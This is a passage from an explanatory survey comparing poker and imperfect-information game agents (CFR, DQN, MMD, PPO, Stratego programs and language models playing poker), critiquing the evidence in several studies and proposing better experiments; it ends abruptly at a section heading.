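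This CFR agent also trained against the DQN agent instead of against itself, so CFR's usual guarantee of approaching an equilibrium did not apply. The researchers acknowledge that their training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play and that the volatile win rates showed a lack of convergence. They nevertheless conclude that CFR had a slight advantage because it computes an equilibrium that opponents cannot exploit on average. They did not report either agent's exploitability.

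Incomplete training could explain some of CFR's extra bluffs. In situations the agent rarely reached in training, its average policy can still contain a lot of the random raising it started with, including raises with weak cards. If so, more training might reduce the bluffing. The published results can't show whether this happened.

The agents' similar win rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to Začiragić's thesis, the researchers tried different DQN settings for the six-card experiment and picked the combination whose win rate was closest to CFR's. They used the same network size, learning rate and several other settings in the 52-card experiment. The similarity may therefore partly reflect this selection. Win rates also measure games won, not chips, so one agent could still have been well ahead in winnings.

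### The opposite result in the six-card game

In Začiragić's six-card experiment, DQN bluffed far more than CFR. The agents trained together for 10,000 games, a tenth as many as in the later experiment, and then played 100,000 more. The detector counted any raise with an unpaired jack or queen as a bluff. DQN raised about 26,000 times with queens and nearly 18,000 times with jacks, while CFR bluffed mostly with queens.

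However, these counts do not match the recorded responses. In a two-player game, every raise must lead to a fold, a call or another raise. DQN's roughly 44,000 bluffs should have produced about 44,000 responses from CFR, but the charts show only about 19,000. They also show more than 40,000 responses by DQN to CFR's bluffs, even though CFR supposedly bluffed much less. The figures would make more sense if one set of charts had the agents' names swapped, but the thesis doesn't confirm this, so it is unclear which agent bluffed more.

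The thesis also reports no folds before the public card. Either both agents had learned never to fold there, or the log omitted their folds.

If the response counts are roughly right, about a third of one agent's bluffs succeeded, compared with only about a tenth of the other's. If the agents' names were mixed up, the other agent had the higher rate, but the rates still differed. The later finding of nearly equal success rates therefore did not hold in the smaller game. The experiments used different decks, lengths of training and definitions of a bluff, so it's impossible to say which of these differences mattered.

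The thesis provides clearer evidence that the training opponent affects an agent's results. When both agents had trained only against an opponent that played at random, CFR won 46 per cent of their games against each other, DQN won 36 per cent and the rest were draws. When CFR trained against a frozen copy of that DQN agent, its win rate rose from about 52 to 57 per cent. Začiragić measured bluffing only after the agents had trained together, so the thesis doesn't show whether the training opponent also affects bluffing.

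Each experiment reports results for one pair of agents that trained together. Playing 100,000 evaluation games measures that pair precisely, but it can't show how much another pair would differ after the same training.

In the 52-card study, one DQN agent and one CFR agent often raised with low cards, although nobody had programmed either to bluff. Each made the other fold in roughly a third of those cases. The CFR agent bluffed more often by both detection methods. Both agents mainly called such raises before the public card was revealed and folded to them afterwards. These results are compatible with the researchers' view that bluffing comes from the game and not the algorithm, but they don't test it.

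### A more decisive experiment

A better experiment would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training opponent. Researchers could train CFR and DQN agents both in self-play and against each other, repeating each combination perhaps ten times with different random seeds. If CFR agents consistently bluffed more than DQN agents whatever they trained against, the algorithm would be the likely cause. If the amount of bluffing depended mainly on the training opponent, the original comparison would have been misleading.

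The next step should be to calculate every agent's exploitability. The 52-card game has only 132,600 combinations of two private cards and a public card, so an exact calculation should be feasible. This would show which CFR agents were close to equilibrium and whether bluffing decreased as they improved.

Every agent should also play the same frozen opponents, with the same cards and from both positions. One could follow a near-equilibrium policy, another could fold too often, and a third could call too often. Researchers would compare average winnings in chips. Differences in bluff success would then reflect when each agent chose to bluff.

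Researchers could read each agent's action probabilities directly instead of inferring bluffs from the log. They could count a raise as a bluff if it earns at least as much as checking or calling, but would earn less if the opponent never folded. This definition excludes raises with the best hand and careless raises that lose chips. It also doesn't require assumptions about intent or a fixed cut-off between nines and tens. A player that raises at random would provide a baseline.

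Finally, researchers could change the size of the bets. Kuhn found that when the bet in his game is half the ante, the first player should bluff with exactly a fifth of jacks, and that when the bet is between one and two times the ante, the first player should never bluff. In Leduc hold'em, doubling the bet after the public card from four chips to eight would raise the break-even folding rate from a half to two thirds in a four-chip pot. Researchers could then retrain the agents to see whether CFR and DQN changed their bluffing and folding by similar amounts, and whether the differences between them remained.

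## Neural networks trained with and without game-theoretic methods

Začiragić and colleagues compared only one pair of agents. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven ways of training a neural network over 7,000 training runs, and calculated exactly how exploitable the resulting policies were. Some of the methods came from game theory, and others were general-purpose policy gradient methods, which many researchers had expected to fail in games with hidden information.

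### The case against plain self-play

In plain self-play, an agent trains against the current copy of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that mostly plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Whenever training stops, the agent may have a highly exploitable policy. Game theory has three older methods for avoiding this, and researchers have built neural versions of each.

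*Fictitious play* finds a best response to the average of all earlier policies instead of to the latest one. If it starts with rock and repeats its last choice when two options tie, it plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times and so on. The runs get longer, but each is a smaller share of the history, so the average approaches an even mixture of the three moves. In Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a DQN agent learns the best response while a second network learns to imitate the agent's average past behaviour.

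*Double oracle* keeps a list of policies. At each step it finds an equilibrium of the game in which players may choose only from the list, then adds a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with only rock, it adds paper. When rock and paper are the only choices, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so it adds scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability. PSRO (policy-space response oracles) uses reinforcement learning to find each best response.

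The third approach is CFR, whose neural versions usually learn from sampled games because they cannot go through the whole game tree. The simplest versions correct for the sampling by dividing each result by the probability of the moves that led to it. A win after a one-in-1,000 sequence of moves is therefore multiplied by 1,000, and networks learn poorly from such noisy data. A later method, ESCHER, avoids this division but has to explore with uniformly random moves, so its samples may include too little of the play that matters.

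The exact forms of all three methods provably converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But fictitious play and double oracle can be slow, and their neural versions must solve a reinforcement learning problem at every step. Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact, table-based solvers for 512 cycles. In three of their five games, fictitious play was then roughly 190 to 800 times as exploitable as discounted CFR, a variant of CFR that gives less weight to early regrets.

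### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, presented a simpler alternative called magnetic mirror descent, or MMD. It was the first standard reinforcement learning algorithm to perform about as well as CFR in games small enough to store the policy in a table. Each update picks the new policy that maximises

average value of its actions − λ × distance from the magnet − (1/η) × distance from the current policy

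The first term rewards actions that earn more. On its own, it would put all the probability on whichever action currently looks best.

The second term pulls the policy toward a reference policy called the *magnet*, with strength λ. The magnet usually picks every legal action equally often, which makes the term work much like PPO's bonus for randomness.

The third term limits how far the policy can move in one update. A larger step size η allows a bigger change.

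The distance in both cases is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = sum over actions of [new probability × ln(new probability / reference probability)]

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and large when the new policy often takes actions that the reference policy rarely takes. For a single decision, the best new policy has a simple form, where ∝ means "proportional to":

new probability ∝ (current probability × magnet probability^(λη) × e^(η × value))^(1 / (1 + λη))

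Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors play rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Rock then earns 0 on average, paper +1/4 and scissors −1/4. With η = 1 and no magnet, the update changes the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors to 49%, 32% and 19%. With a uniform magnet and λ = 0.2, it changes them to 47%, 32% and 21%.

That small difference determines whether the policy converges. Near the even mixture, each update without a magnet moves the policy about 15 per cent further away, so it spirals outward. With λ = 0.2, each update moves it about 4 per cent closer. A weaker magnet is enough when the steps are smaller, such as λ = 0.02 at η = 0.1.

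Fictitious play, double oracle and CFR all prevent cycling by averaging or mixing many policies. MMD damps the cycling directly, so its latest policy can be used without averaging or mixing. This may explain why a general-purpose method can do what the game-theoretic methods were designed to do.

However, the pull can also keep worse actions in use. Once the updates settle down, a uniform magnet makes each action's probability proportional to e^(value/λ). With two actions and λ = 0.05, an action that earns 0.1 less than the other still gets 12 per cent of the probability. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out that MMD with a fixed magnet is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, where players make large mistakes less often than small ones but never stop making either. The resulting strategy's exploitability therefore stays above zero.

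One remedy is to reduce λ during training. Another is R-NaD (regularised Nash dynamics), which reduces the rewards when a player strays from a reference policy and periodically replaces that reference with the current policy. In theory, this leads to a Nash equilibrium.

PPO has close equivalents of all three MMD terms. It limits its step size by clipping, which removes the benefit of changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. Rudolph and colleagues therefore proposed that PPO and similar methods should also work in these games with proper tuning.

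*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a regularised policy-gradient method approaches a regularised equilibrium in self-play. The guarantee covers the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one.

### Seven algorithms and five games

Rudolph and colleagues used five games with between 6 million and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in six-card Leduc hold'em, the usual test for such methods. One was Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players make rising claims about all four. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A player who tries to use an occupied cell loses a turn in the "abrupt"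 versions and tries another cell in the ordinary ones.

The researchers represented each game in a form about 1,000 times more compact than its game tree, which let them calculate exact exploitability in under two minutes. They tested NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, R-NaD, PPO, MMD and PPG (phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO with an extra training phase). For each algorithm and game, they trained 50 combinations of settings for 10 million steps, with three random seeds each. They then reran the five best combinations with ten new seeds, so that the result would not depend on a lucky first run.

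PPO, PPG and MMD did best, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game.

Scores in these games run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, so an agent with an exploitability of 1 loses every game to a best response. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, PSRO's exploitability was 0.99 for the median combination of settings and 0.79 at the cutoff for the best 10%. In Abrupt Dark Hex, the figures were 1.00 and 0.75. MMD's exploitability was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. The MMD figures are approximate exploitabilities and may be somewhat too low, but the gap between the two methods is very large.

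The researchers also chose one policy from each algorithm and played them against each other. The table shows MMD's average score in three of the games.

| MMD's opponent | Liar's Dice | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| PPG | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| NFSP | +0.09 | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| ESCHER | +0.32 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| PSRO | +0.49 | +0.35 | +0.40 |

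Liar's Dice has no draws, so MMD's score of +0.49 against PSRO means that it won about three quarters of their games. In all five games, the three policy gradient methods' average scores against each other were within 0.03 of zero.

Game-theoretic solvers still get much closer to equilibrium when they can store the whole game. In the two games with MMD figures, table-based discounted CFR reached an exploitability of about 0.001 or less, more than a hundred times lower than MMD's. The comparison is about how to train a neural network when the game is too large to store, so it doesn't show that policy gradient methods are better than game-theoretic ones in general.

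### Why earlier tests missed it

PPO often appeared in earlier papers as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues found that policy gradient methods such as PPO did best on average when the weight on the bonus for randomness was between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular software libraries set this weight between 0 and 0.01 by default, which suits problems with a single agent. Researchers who used the defaults would therefore have seen PPO perform poorly, as they expected.

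The mistake was also hard to notice, because hardly anyone could calculate exploitability in games of this size. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Sokota says the field had not done the engineering needed to evaluate the algorithms rigorously.

### Limits and later evidence

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar. They tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and neural CFR, though there are dozens of variants. All the algorithms seemed to keep improving after 10 million steps, so longer training could change their ranking.

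The tuning may also have favoured policy gradients. The researchers searched around default values, mostly from one-eighth to eight times the default. For the policy gradient methods, they started the bonus for randomness at 0.05, a value from earlier work on MMD. NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc hold'em, a far smaller game. This objection is weaker for ESCHER, whose starting values came from tests on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger version of Dark Hex. For PSRO, the researchers also tried training each best response for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000, but the results got worse.

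Newer versions of the game-theoretic methods might do better. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports low exploitability for an improved PSRO, but its test games include much smaller ones, such as Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) reports that PSRO came closer to equilibrium than the paper's own policy gradient method in a one-shot game with a continuous range of actions, where PSRO could keep adding new strategies to its mixture. This supports Rudolph and colleagues' warning that the ranking will not be the same in every game.

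The best independent support comes from *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). Generals.io is a strategy game on a grid where players see only their own territory and the cells next to it. The researchers used PPO to train an agent against its current self, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The researchers did not train a game-theoretic agent for comparison, so their result shows that plain self-play can be enough but does not show that it is better.

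### Two Stratego programs

Stratego is a much larger test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until the piece attacks or is attacked. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em.

DeepMind trained its program DeepNash with R-NaD. In 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games against people on the website Gravon. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They built a successor called Ataraxos and argue that the opponents on Gravon were far below the top level.

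Ataraxos trains by self-play with updates like those of MMD. The pull toward random play and the step size start large and shrink together. When the researchers reduced the pull too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. During a game, Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move many times and makes one more MMD update before choosing a move.

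In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost at least $3 million at 2025 prices.

Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, so he could have reused any weakness he found. The series is therefore better evidence of robustness than single games against unsuspecting opponents. But 20 games still test a player less thoroughly than a trained attacker would. Such an attacker found a weakness in KataGo that had long gone unnoticed.

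The two Stratego programs, DeepNash and Ataraxos, do not establish whether different training methods lead to the same play. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the programs have never played each other. Players noticed that Ataraxos differs from top human players. It puts its flag in a back corner more often, rarely uses some common bluffs and uses others that people consider too risky. However, Ataraxos was also much stronger than its human opponents, so these differences do not show that equally strong players can have different styles.

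### Equal scores, unknown policies

PPO, PPG and MMD come closer to such a case because they were about equal in both exploitability and head-to-head play. They may still have played differently, as equally exploitable policies can in Kuhn poker.

Dark Hex on a 3×3 board is an extreme example. Rudolph and colleagues found a strategy that always wins for the first player in the ordinary version. The second player's policy therefore cannot affect exploitability, because the first player's best response beats any policy. Two agents with zero exploitability could make completely different moves as second player, and one might win far more often than the other against a first player who makes mistakes.

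Rudolph and colleagues compared the agents' scores but not their action probabilities. Their released software, exp-a-spiel, would allow both comparisons. *NashPG* (2025) has already used it to calculate exploitability after recording a learned policy's probabilities at every information set. Researchers could record the same probabilities for a PPO agent and an MMD agent with equal exploitability, then measure the distance between the two policies, weighted by reach probability.

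A comparison of strategies would also need to measure how much two runs of the same algorithm differ. If a PPO agent's strategy differs from an MMD agent's no more than it differs from that of another PPO agent trained with a different random seed, the choice between those algorithms has little effect on play. If it differs much more, the algorithm matters even though the scores are equal. Adding NFSP would help in the games where it matched the others, because PPO and MMD both encourage random play, which could make their strategies alike.

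Finally, researchers could calculate the best response to each agent and play it against the others. If the best response to the PPO agent wins as much from the MMD agent, that would suggest the two agents share weaknesses. If it wins nothing, they are equally exploitable because of different mistakes.

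## Language models at the poker table

Language models are a third kind of poker player. Companies train them mainly to predict text, including strategy books, expert commentary and forum discussions. A model can therefore explain pot odds and bluffing before it has played a hand, even if its training never rewarded it for winning chips.

### From a description to an action

Software lets a language model play poker by describing in words the model's cards, the public cards, the betting so far and the stack sizes. The model usually writes some reasoning and then names an action, such as calling or raising to 300 chips. The software checks that the action is legal, plays it and writes a new description for the model's next decision.

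Like any other player, a language model has a policy: given a description of the hand, it chooses each action with some probability. The model builds its reply piece by piece, and the software normally picks each piece at random using the model's probabilities, so the same description can lead to a fold one time and a call the next. If the software always picks the most probable piece, the play becomes deterministic. The instructions are also part of the policy, since the same model can play quite differently under different prompts.

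Human writing about poker is an uneven guide to equilibrium play. People tend to write about memorable hands and recommend a single action, and they rarely say how often to take it. In their study of language models and solvers, Wang and colleagues further trained an open model on posts from the poker forum Two Plus Two. The model picked up terms such as "range" and "bluff" but still tended to judge each hand on its own strength. They describe this pilot but report no scores.

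Provost and colleagues found a similar habit in a much stronger model, GPT-5.3. Facing a raise in the big blind, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed this could safely fold most hands to its re-raises. Provost and colleagues think such models are probably highly exploitable, but they measured only chips won and lost.

### Playing by written rules

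In their test, GPT-5.3 was given only a description of each hand and lost 160 mbb/g to GTO Wizard AI over 5,000 hands. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from almost three years earlier, lost 1,362. *PokerSkill* reports an attempt to reduce such losses further with rules written by experienced players.

At each decision, ordinary software works out what kind of hand the model holds, what the public cards make possible and what the betting so far suggests. It then adds only the relevant advice to the prompt. The rules cover about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand, and give most hands one budget for betting and another for calling. A pair that uses the highest public card can typically support bets in two rounds and calls in three, while a middling pair can support calls in only one or two. Bigger bets use up more of the budget. The software removes actions that go over budget, and the model chooses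 from the rest.

The table gives results against GTO Wizard AI in mbb/g, with margins of one standard error. Most of the results come from tests in April and May 2026.

| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| No language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

In the last row, the software took the first action that the rules allowed. It lost exactly as much as GPT-5.5 did on its own, although the software followed a fixed procedure and GPT-5.5 relied on what it had learned. *PokerSkill* does not compare their actions, but GPT-5.5 with the rules did 75 mbb/g better than either, which suggests that the two players made different mistakes and that each corrected some of the other's.

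The evidence is weaker for the Claude models. Opus 4.7's improvement is too small to rule out chance, and neither Claude model did reliably better with the rules than the rules did alone. For Opus 4.6 without the rules, Provost and colleagues give a margin of ±86 instead of ±44. The ±86 may be a 95 per cent margin, but if it is a standard error, that model's improvement could also be due to chance.

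*PokerSkill* describes this as expert-level play. All three models with the rules lost less than Slumbot, which lost 194 mbb/g to the same opponent in a separate match. However, GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, and nobody measured the models' exploitability.

The system needs no poker training and runs no solver during play, but solvers still influenced it. The experts had spent years studying game theory, and their rules include tables of how often to take each action in 12 situations before the flop.

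### Asking a solver

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach with ToolPoker, a system that lets the model consult a CFR solver. Before acting, the model sends the situation to a program that runs the solver and returns an action along with figures such as the chance of winning. The model uses these to write an explanation and choose its action.

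They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They first trained it to imitate a few thousand worked examples that included calls to the solver. They then used PPO to reward it for matching the solver's action, using the right format and calling the tool successfully.

Each match consisted of 50 deals, each played from both seats, for a total of 100 games. The big blind was two chips. The table shows total chips won or lost in matches against computed players. Deep CFR is a neural-network version of CFR.

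| Language model | Leduc hold'em, against CFR+ | Limit hold'em, against Deep CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −68.5 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ToolPoker | −3 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | −167 |
| o4-mini | −8 | −117 |

ToolPoker came close to CFR in both games, but the matches were too short to show that they are equal. If one hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of five big blinds, the 95 per cent margin of error on 100 hands is about ±200 chips, though replaying the same deals from both seats reduces it somewhat. In Leduc, GPT-4o and o4-mini did almost as well against CFR+ without a solver.

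A near tie is also expected from the design, because a model that always copies the solver's action has the solver's policy, whatever it writes beforehand. Dai and colleagues attribute the small losses to occasional errors in using the tool. They measured chips won and lost and the quality of the model's reasoning, but not exploitability.

### Slumbot and weaker opponents

*CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, tested agents built on the language model Qwen 3.5 Plus. The simplest version received the state of the hand and had to reply with an action and no explanation. Li ran it against Slumbot for 1,000 hands, along with a DQN agent and two players that followed formulas based on their chance of winning.

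| Player | Result against Slumbot (mbb/g) | Hands won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off for chance of winning | −1,010 | 37% |
| Estimated value of each action | −1,111 | 81% |
| DQN | −1,205 | 39% |
| Language model | −1,319 | 25% |

The four results are too close to tell apart. If the standard deviation is 24 big blinds per hand, as it was in DeepStack's match with professionals, each result has a margin of error of about ±1,500 mbb/g. The share of hands won is a much more precise measurement. The DQN agent won 39 per cent of its hands and the language model 25 per cent, a gap that chance would almost never produce in 1,000 hands. Because Slumbot's policy is fixed, the two must have played differently, even though their winnings show no detectable difference.

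Li's full system, CEO-Poker, uses the language model for several separate tasks. In one, the model estimates how far the opponent strays from equilibrium, as a number between 0 and 1, and gives a confidence level for that estimate. In others, it proposes a cautious action and an exploitative one. The system multiplies the estimate by the confidence level to set the weight of the exploitative action, so an estimate of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 give it a weight of 0.4. Another version adds a calculator that estimates the chance of winning from 3,000 simulated deals.

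Both versions finished slightly behind Slumbot over 1,000 hands, again too few to tell how large the gap really was. Li then compared Slumbot and the version with the calculator by testing each against four deliberately weak opponents. The last two columns show chips won per hand.

| Opponent | Hands Slumbot played | Hands CEO-Poker played | Slumbot's winnings | CEO-Poker's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
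| Checks or folds | 57% | 81% | 80 | 1,577 |
| Always calls | 55% | 92% | 170 | 3,327 |
| Always raises | 30% | 61% | 540 | 2,759 |
| Always goes all-in | 4% | 57% | 367 | 1,089 |

Li concludes that CEO-Poker is much better than Slumbot at profiting from opponents' mistakes. That is plausible, since Slumbot doesn't try to exploit its opponents, but the figures are not reliable evidence for it. According to the thesis, the first opponent never puts in more than the big blind of 100 chips, so it cannot lose 1,577 chips a hand. Slumbot's results came from online matches and CEO-Poker's from a local simulator, which may have used different stakes or counted chips differently.

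The share of hands a player plays can vary between opponents even when its strategy is fixed. Slumbot's policy never changed, but its rate ranged from 4 to 57 per cent because it faced different bets. Li describes Slumbot's behaviour as comparatively stable, and takes the smaller variation in CEO-Poker's rate as a sign that it adapted to each opponent. CEO-Poker may well have adapted, but showing that would require comparing its actions in the same situations against different opponents.

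### Why the most likely action is a poor test

Researchers can score a model by whether it picks the solver's most likely action, rather than by how many chips it wins. PokerBench, an earlier test with 11,000 solved situations, uses this method. But if the solver varies its action in the same situation, a worse player can score higher.

The purified second player in Kuhn poker, who never bluffs with a jack or calls with a queen, agrees with the solver's most likely action in every situation but is exploitable for 2/9 of a chip per hand. A player who follows the equilibrium exactly isn't exploitable, but would score lower on the test because they take the most likely action only two thirds of the time in those two situations.

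### Comparing whole mixtures

Wang and colleagues avoided this by comparing each model's stated probabilities with the solver's whole mixture. They divided the L1 distance by the number of actions, so with two actions, a distance of 0.2 means the model's probabilities were each off by 20 percentage points.

The short rules given to the models came from a decision tree, which sorts hands by answering a series of questions. The researchers trained the tree to imitate more than 250 million solver decisions, then used it to find hands that the solver plays differently in the same public situation, and turned each contrast into a rule. The table shows the average distance from the solver for eight model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4.

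| What the model received | Distance from the solver's mixture |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus figures from the solver's calculations | 0.256 |
| The same, plus the hand's path through the tree | 0.173 |
| The same, plus a rule contrasting it with other hands | 0.100 |

The solver's figures alone made the answers worse, while contrasts between hands halved the error. In one example, GPT-5.5 held the ten of diamonds and the nine of clubs, with an eight, a six and a five on the table, and faced a raise. It initially folded 88 per cent of the time. The solver never folds this hand, which a seven would turn into a straight. It calls 63 per cent of the time and raises 37 per cent. When given a rule that compared the hand with a weaker one, GPT-5.5 called 59 per cent of the time and raised 41 per cent.

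The study also shows that agreement on the most likely action can miss differences in the rest of a strategy. Wang and colleagues looked at 342 answers where the models had picked the right action before receiving any help. The models still picked it 81 per cent of the time when given the path through the tree and 80 per cent when given the contrasting rule. But their answers were closer to the solver's mixture with the rule (an average distance of 0.101) than with the path (0.156).

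Each configuration faced about 100 test hands, but with the contrasting rule, one version of Gemini gave only 15 usable answers and one version of GPT-5.5 gave only 29. Those two also had the lowest distances. Without them, the average still falls from 0.205 to 0.104, so the main result does not depend on them.

A more serious limit is that the method needs the solver's answer to choose which hands to contrast. The model never sees that answer, but the choice of examples may hint at it, and a player at the table would not have that help. Wang and colleagues calculated exploitability for some of their decision trees, in complete endgames on the river, but not for the language models. They also did not test how many chips the improved answers would win.

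### Styles in public contests

Contests between language models provide longer records of how they play. The largest is Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. It rated the models based on chip counts and on who went broke first.

Vals AI found that models could do well with different styles of play. GPT-5.2 came first. It played relatively many hands, was steadily aggressive, and won most often at showdown. Gemini 3 Flash came third while playing few hands and betting much less aggressively. DeepSeek V3.2 also did well by choosing its hands carefully and making some of the largest bets. Llama 4 Maverick, which played many hands but seldom bet or raised, did badly.

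This supports the idea that different strategies can do about equally well, but the ratings are noisy. Each game lasted only 100 hands, and the same model could finish first in one seating and go broke early in another. Newly added models played at least 50 games, or up to 5,000 hands. The style figures also depend on the opponents at the table.

In a smaller, nine-model event at PokerBattle.ai in 2025, OpenAI's o3 won $36,691 over 3,799 hands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. With a big blind of $20, the gap between them is 40 mbb/g, far too small to be significant over so few hands. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports that many of the models struggled with bluffing and pot odds.

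In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played 15 heads-up matches of 1,000 hands each. GPT-5.2 did best, winning an average of 1,433 mbb/g. If it played each rival once, it played 5,000 hands, so luck is unlikely to explain a lead that large. But its opponents were other language models, and GPT-5.3, a later model from the same company, lost clearly to GTO Wizard AI.

### Do the stated reasons explain the play?

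Unlike a CFR or DQN agent, a language model can give reasons for its actions. Researchers could compare strategies by reading those reasons if they were accurate, but sometimes they clearly are not. Dai and colleagues describe a hand in which Qwen2.5-3B held a ten and a three, wrote that folding was best, and then raised.

To measure how common this is, they had GPT-4.1-mini rate how well each model's actions matched its reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 2. The models scored between 1.53 and 1.88, so most actions fitted the reasoning. The sample was only 20 pieces of reasoning per model, and GPT-4.1-mini also rated its own reasoning. A high score shows that the reasoning and the action agree, but not that the reasoning led to the action.

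Their training experiments give stronger grounds for doubt. In one, Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate professional-style reasoning and then practised against itself. Its score for game-theoretic reasoning in Leduc hold'em rose from 0.95 to 1.89 out of 2, while its score for factual accuracy barely changed. Its average loss against four conventional programs grew from 73 to 112 chips per 100 games. That increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that its play improved along with its reasoning score.

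A model's reasons can also be false and still explain what it did. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. *PokerSkill* quotes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it had a king and a queen that matched nothing on the board, when it had three fours. If the model then gives up the pot, the mistaken belief may be the cause. In a log of only the cards and actions, that decision would look like a strange strategic choice.

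A model can get a good result with unreliable reasoning. Vals AI published the reasoning behind a hand in which a model won 467 chips with a pair of aces. The model wrote that the flop offered "no obvious straight or flush draws", but two of the three cards were hearts, so an opponent holding two hearts needed only one more for a flush. It also described a bet of 150 chips as about a third of its stack, but wrote that the bet would leave it with 59, which means it was betting more than two-thirds.

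Mixed strategies pose a further problem. When a solver calls with a hand 63 per cent of the time and raises 37 per cent of the time, both actions are worth almost the same, so arguing that calling is better cannot explain why the player sometimes raises. The reason depends on the whole set of hands the player might hold, and Provost and colleagues found that language models seldom account for it.

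With ToolPoker, the model's explanations scored close to the maximum for accuracy and consistency because it could quote the solver's figures. But when the model follows the tool, CFR's running totals of regret determine the action, and the written argument comments on a choice the solver has already made.

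## Does the game or the algorithm fix the strategy?

Začiragić and colleagues took the similar success rates of their two Leduc agents as a sign that bluffing belongs to the game and not to the algorithm. A broader version of this idea is that all strong players of a game end up playing alike. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Strong training lowers a player's exploitability.
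2. A player with low exploitability is close to an equilibrium policy.
3. A game's equilibrium policies are few and similar.
4. Strong players therefore behave alike, whatever algorithm produced them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise has exceptions.

### Training to beat a field

Self-play often lowers exploitability, as it did for the networks Rudolph and colleagues trained with PPO and MMD. But a developer can also train an agent to win as much as possible from a particular field of opponents.

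In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) used PPO to train an agent in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. It played against earlier versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players, including one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds. The agent's network also receives a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. The table shows how much the agent won from flawed players, in big blinds per hand, with and without that record.

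| Opponents | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, flawed players from training | +1.10 | +0.54 |
| Leduc, new flawed players | +1.16 | +0.52 |
| Kuhn, flawed players from training | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Kuhn, new flawed players | +0.10 | +0.03 |

A comparison agent trained only against strong versions of itself won about 0.5 big blinds per hand from the first group of Leduc players, roughly half as much as AlphaExploitem. The two agents must have played very differently against these weak players, even though both nearly broke even against a near-perfect opponent, a computed equilibrium policy for Leduc.

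A player that nearly ties with an equilibrium policy may still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock ties on average with uniform random play, but it loses every round to paper. Even without its record, AlphaExploitem won more from the flawed Leduc poker players than the equilibrium policy did, so training against them had probably also changed how it played against unfamiliar opponents.

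Agents that learn by playing themselves can also keep large weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo showed. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm note that programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top human players, but that the players learned to beat the programs with experience. They suggest this may have happened because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

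### Low exploitability can be far from equilibrium

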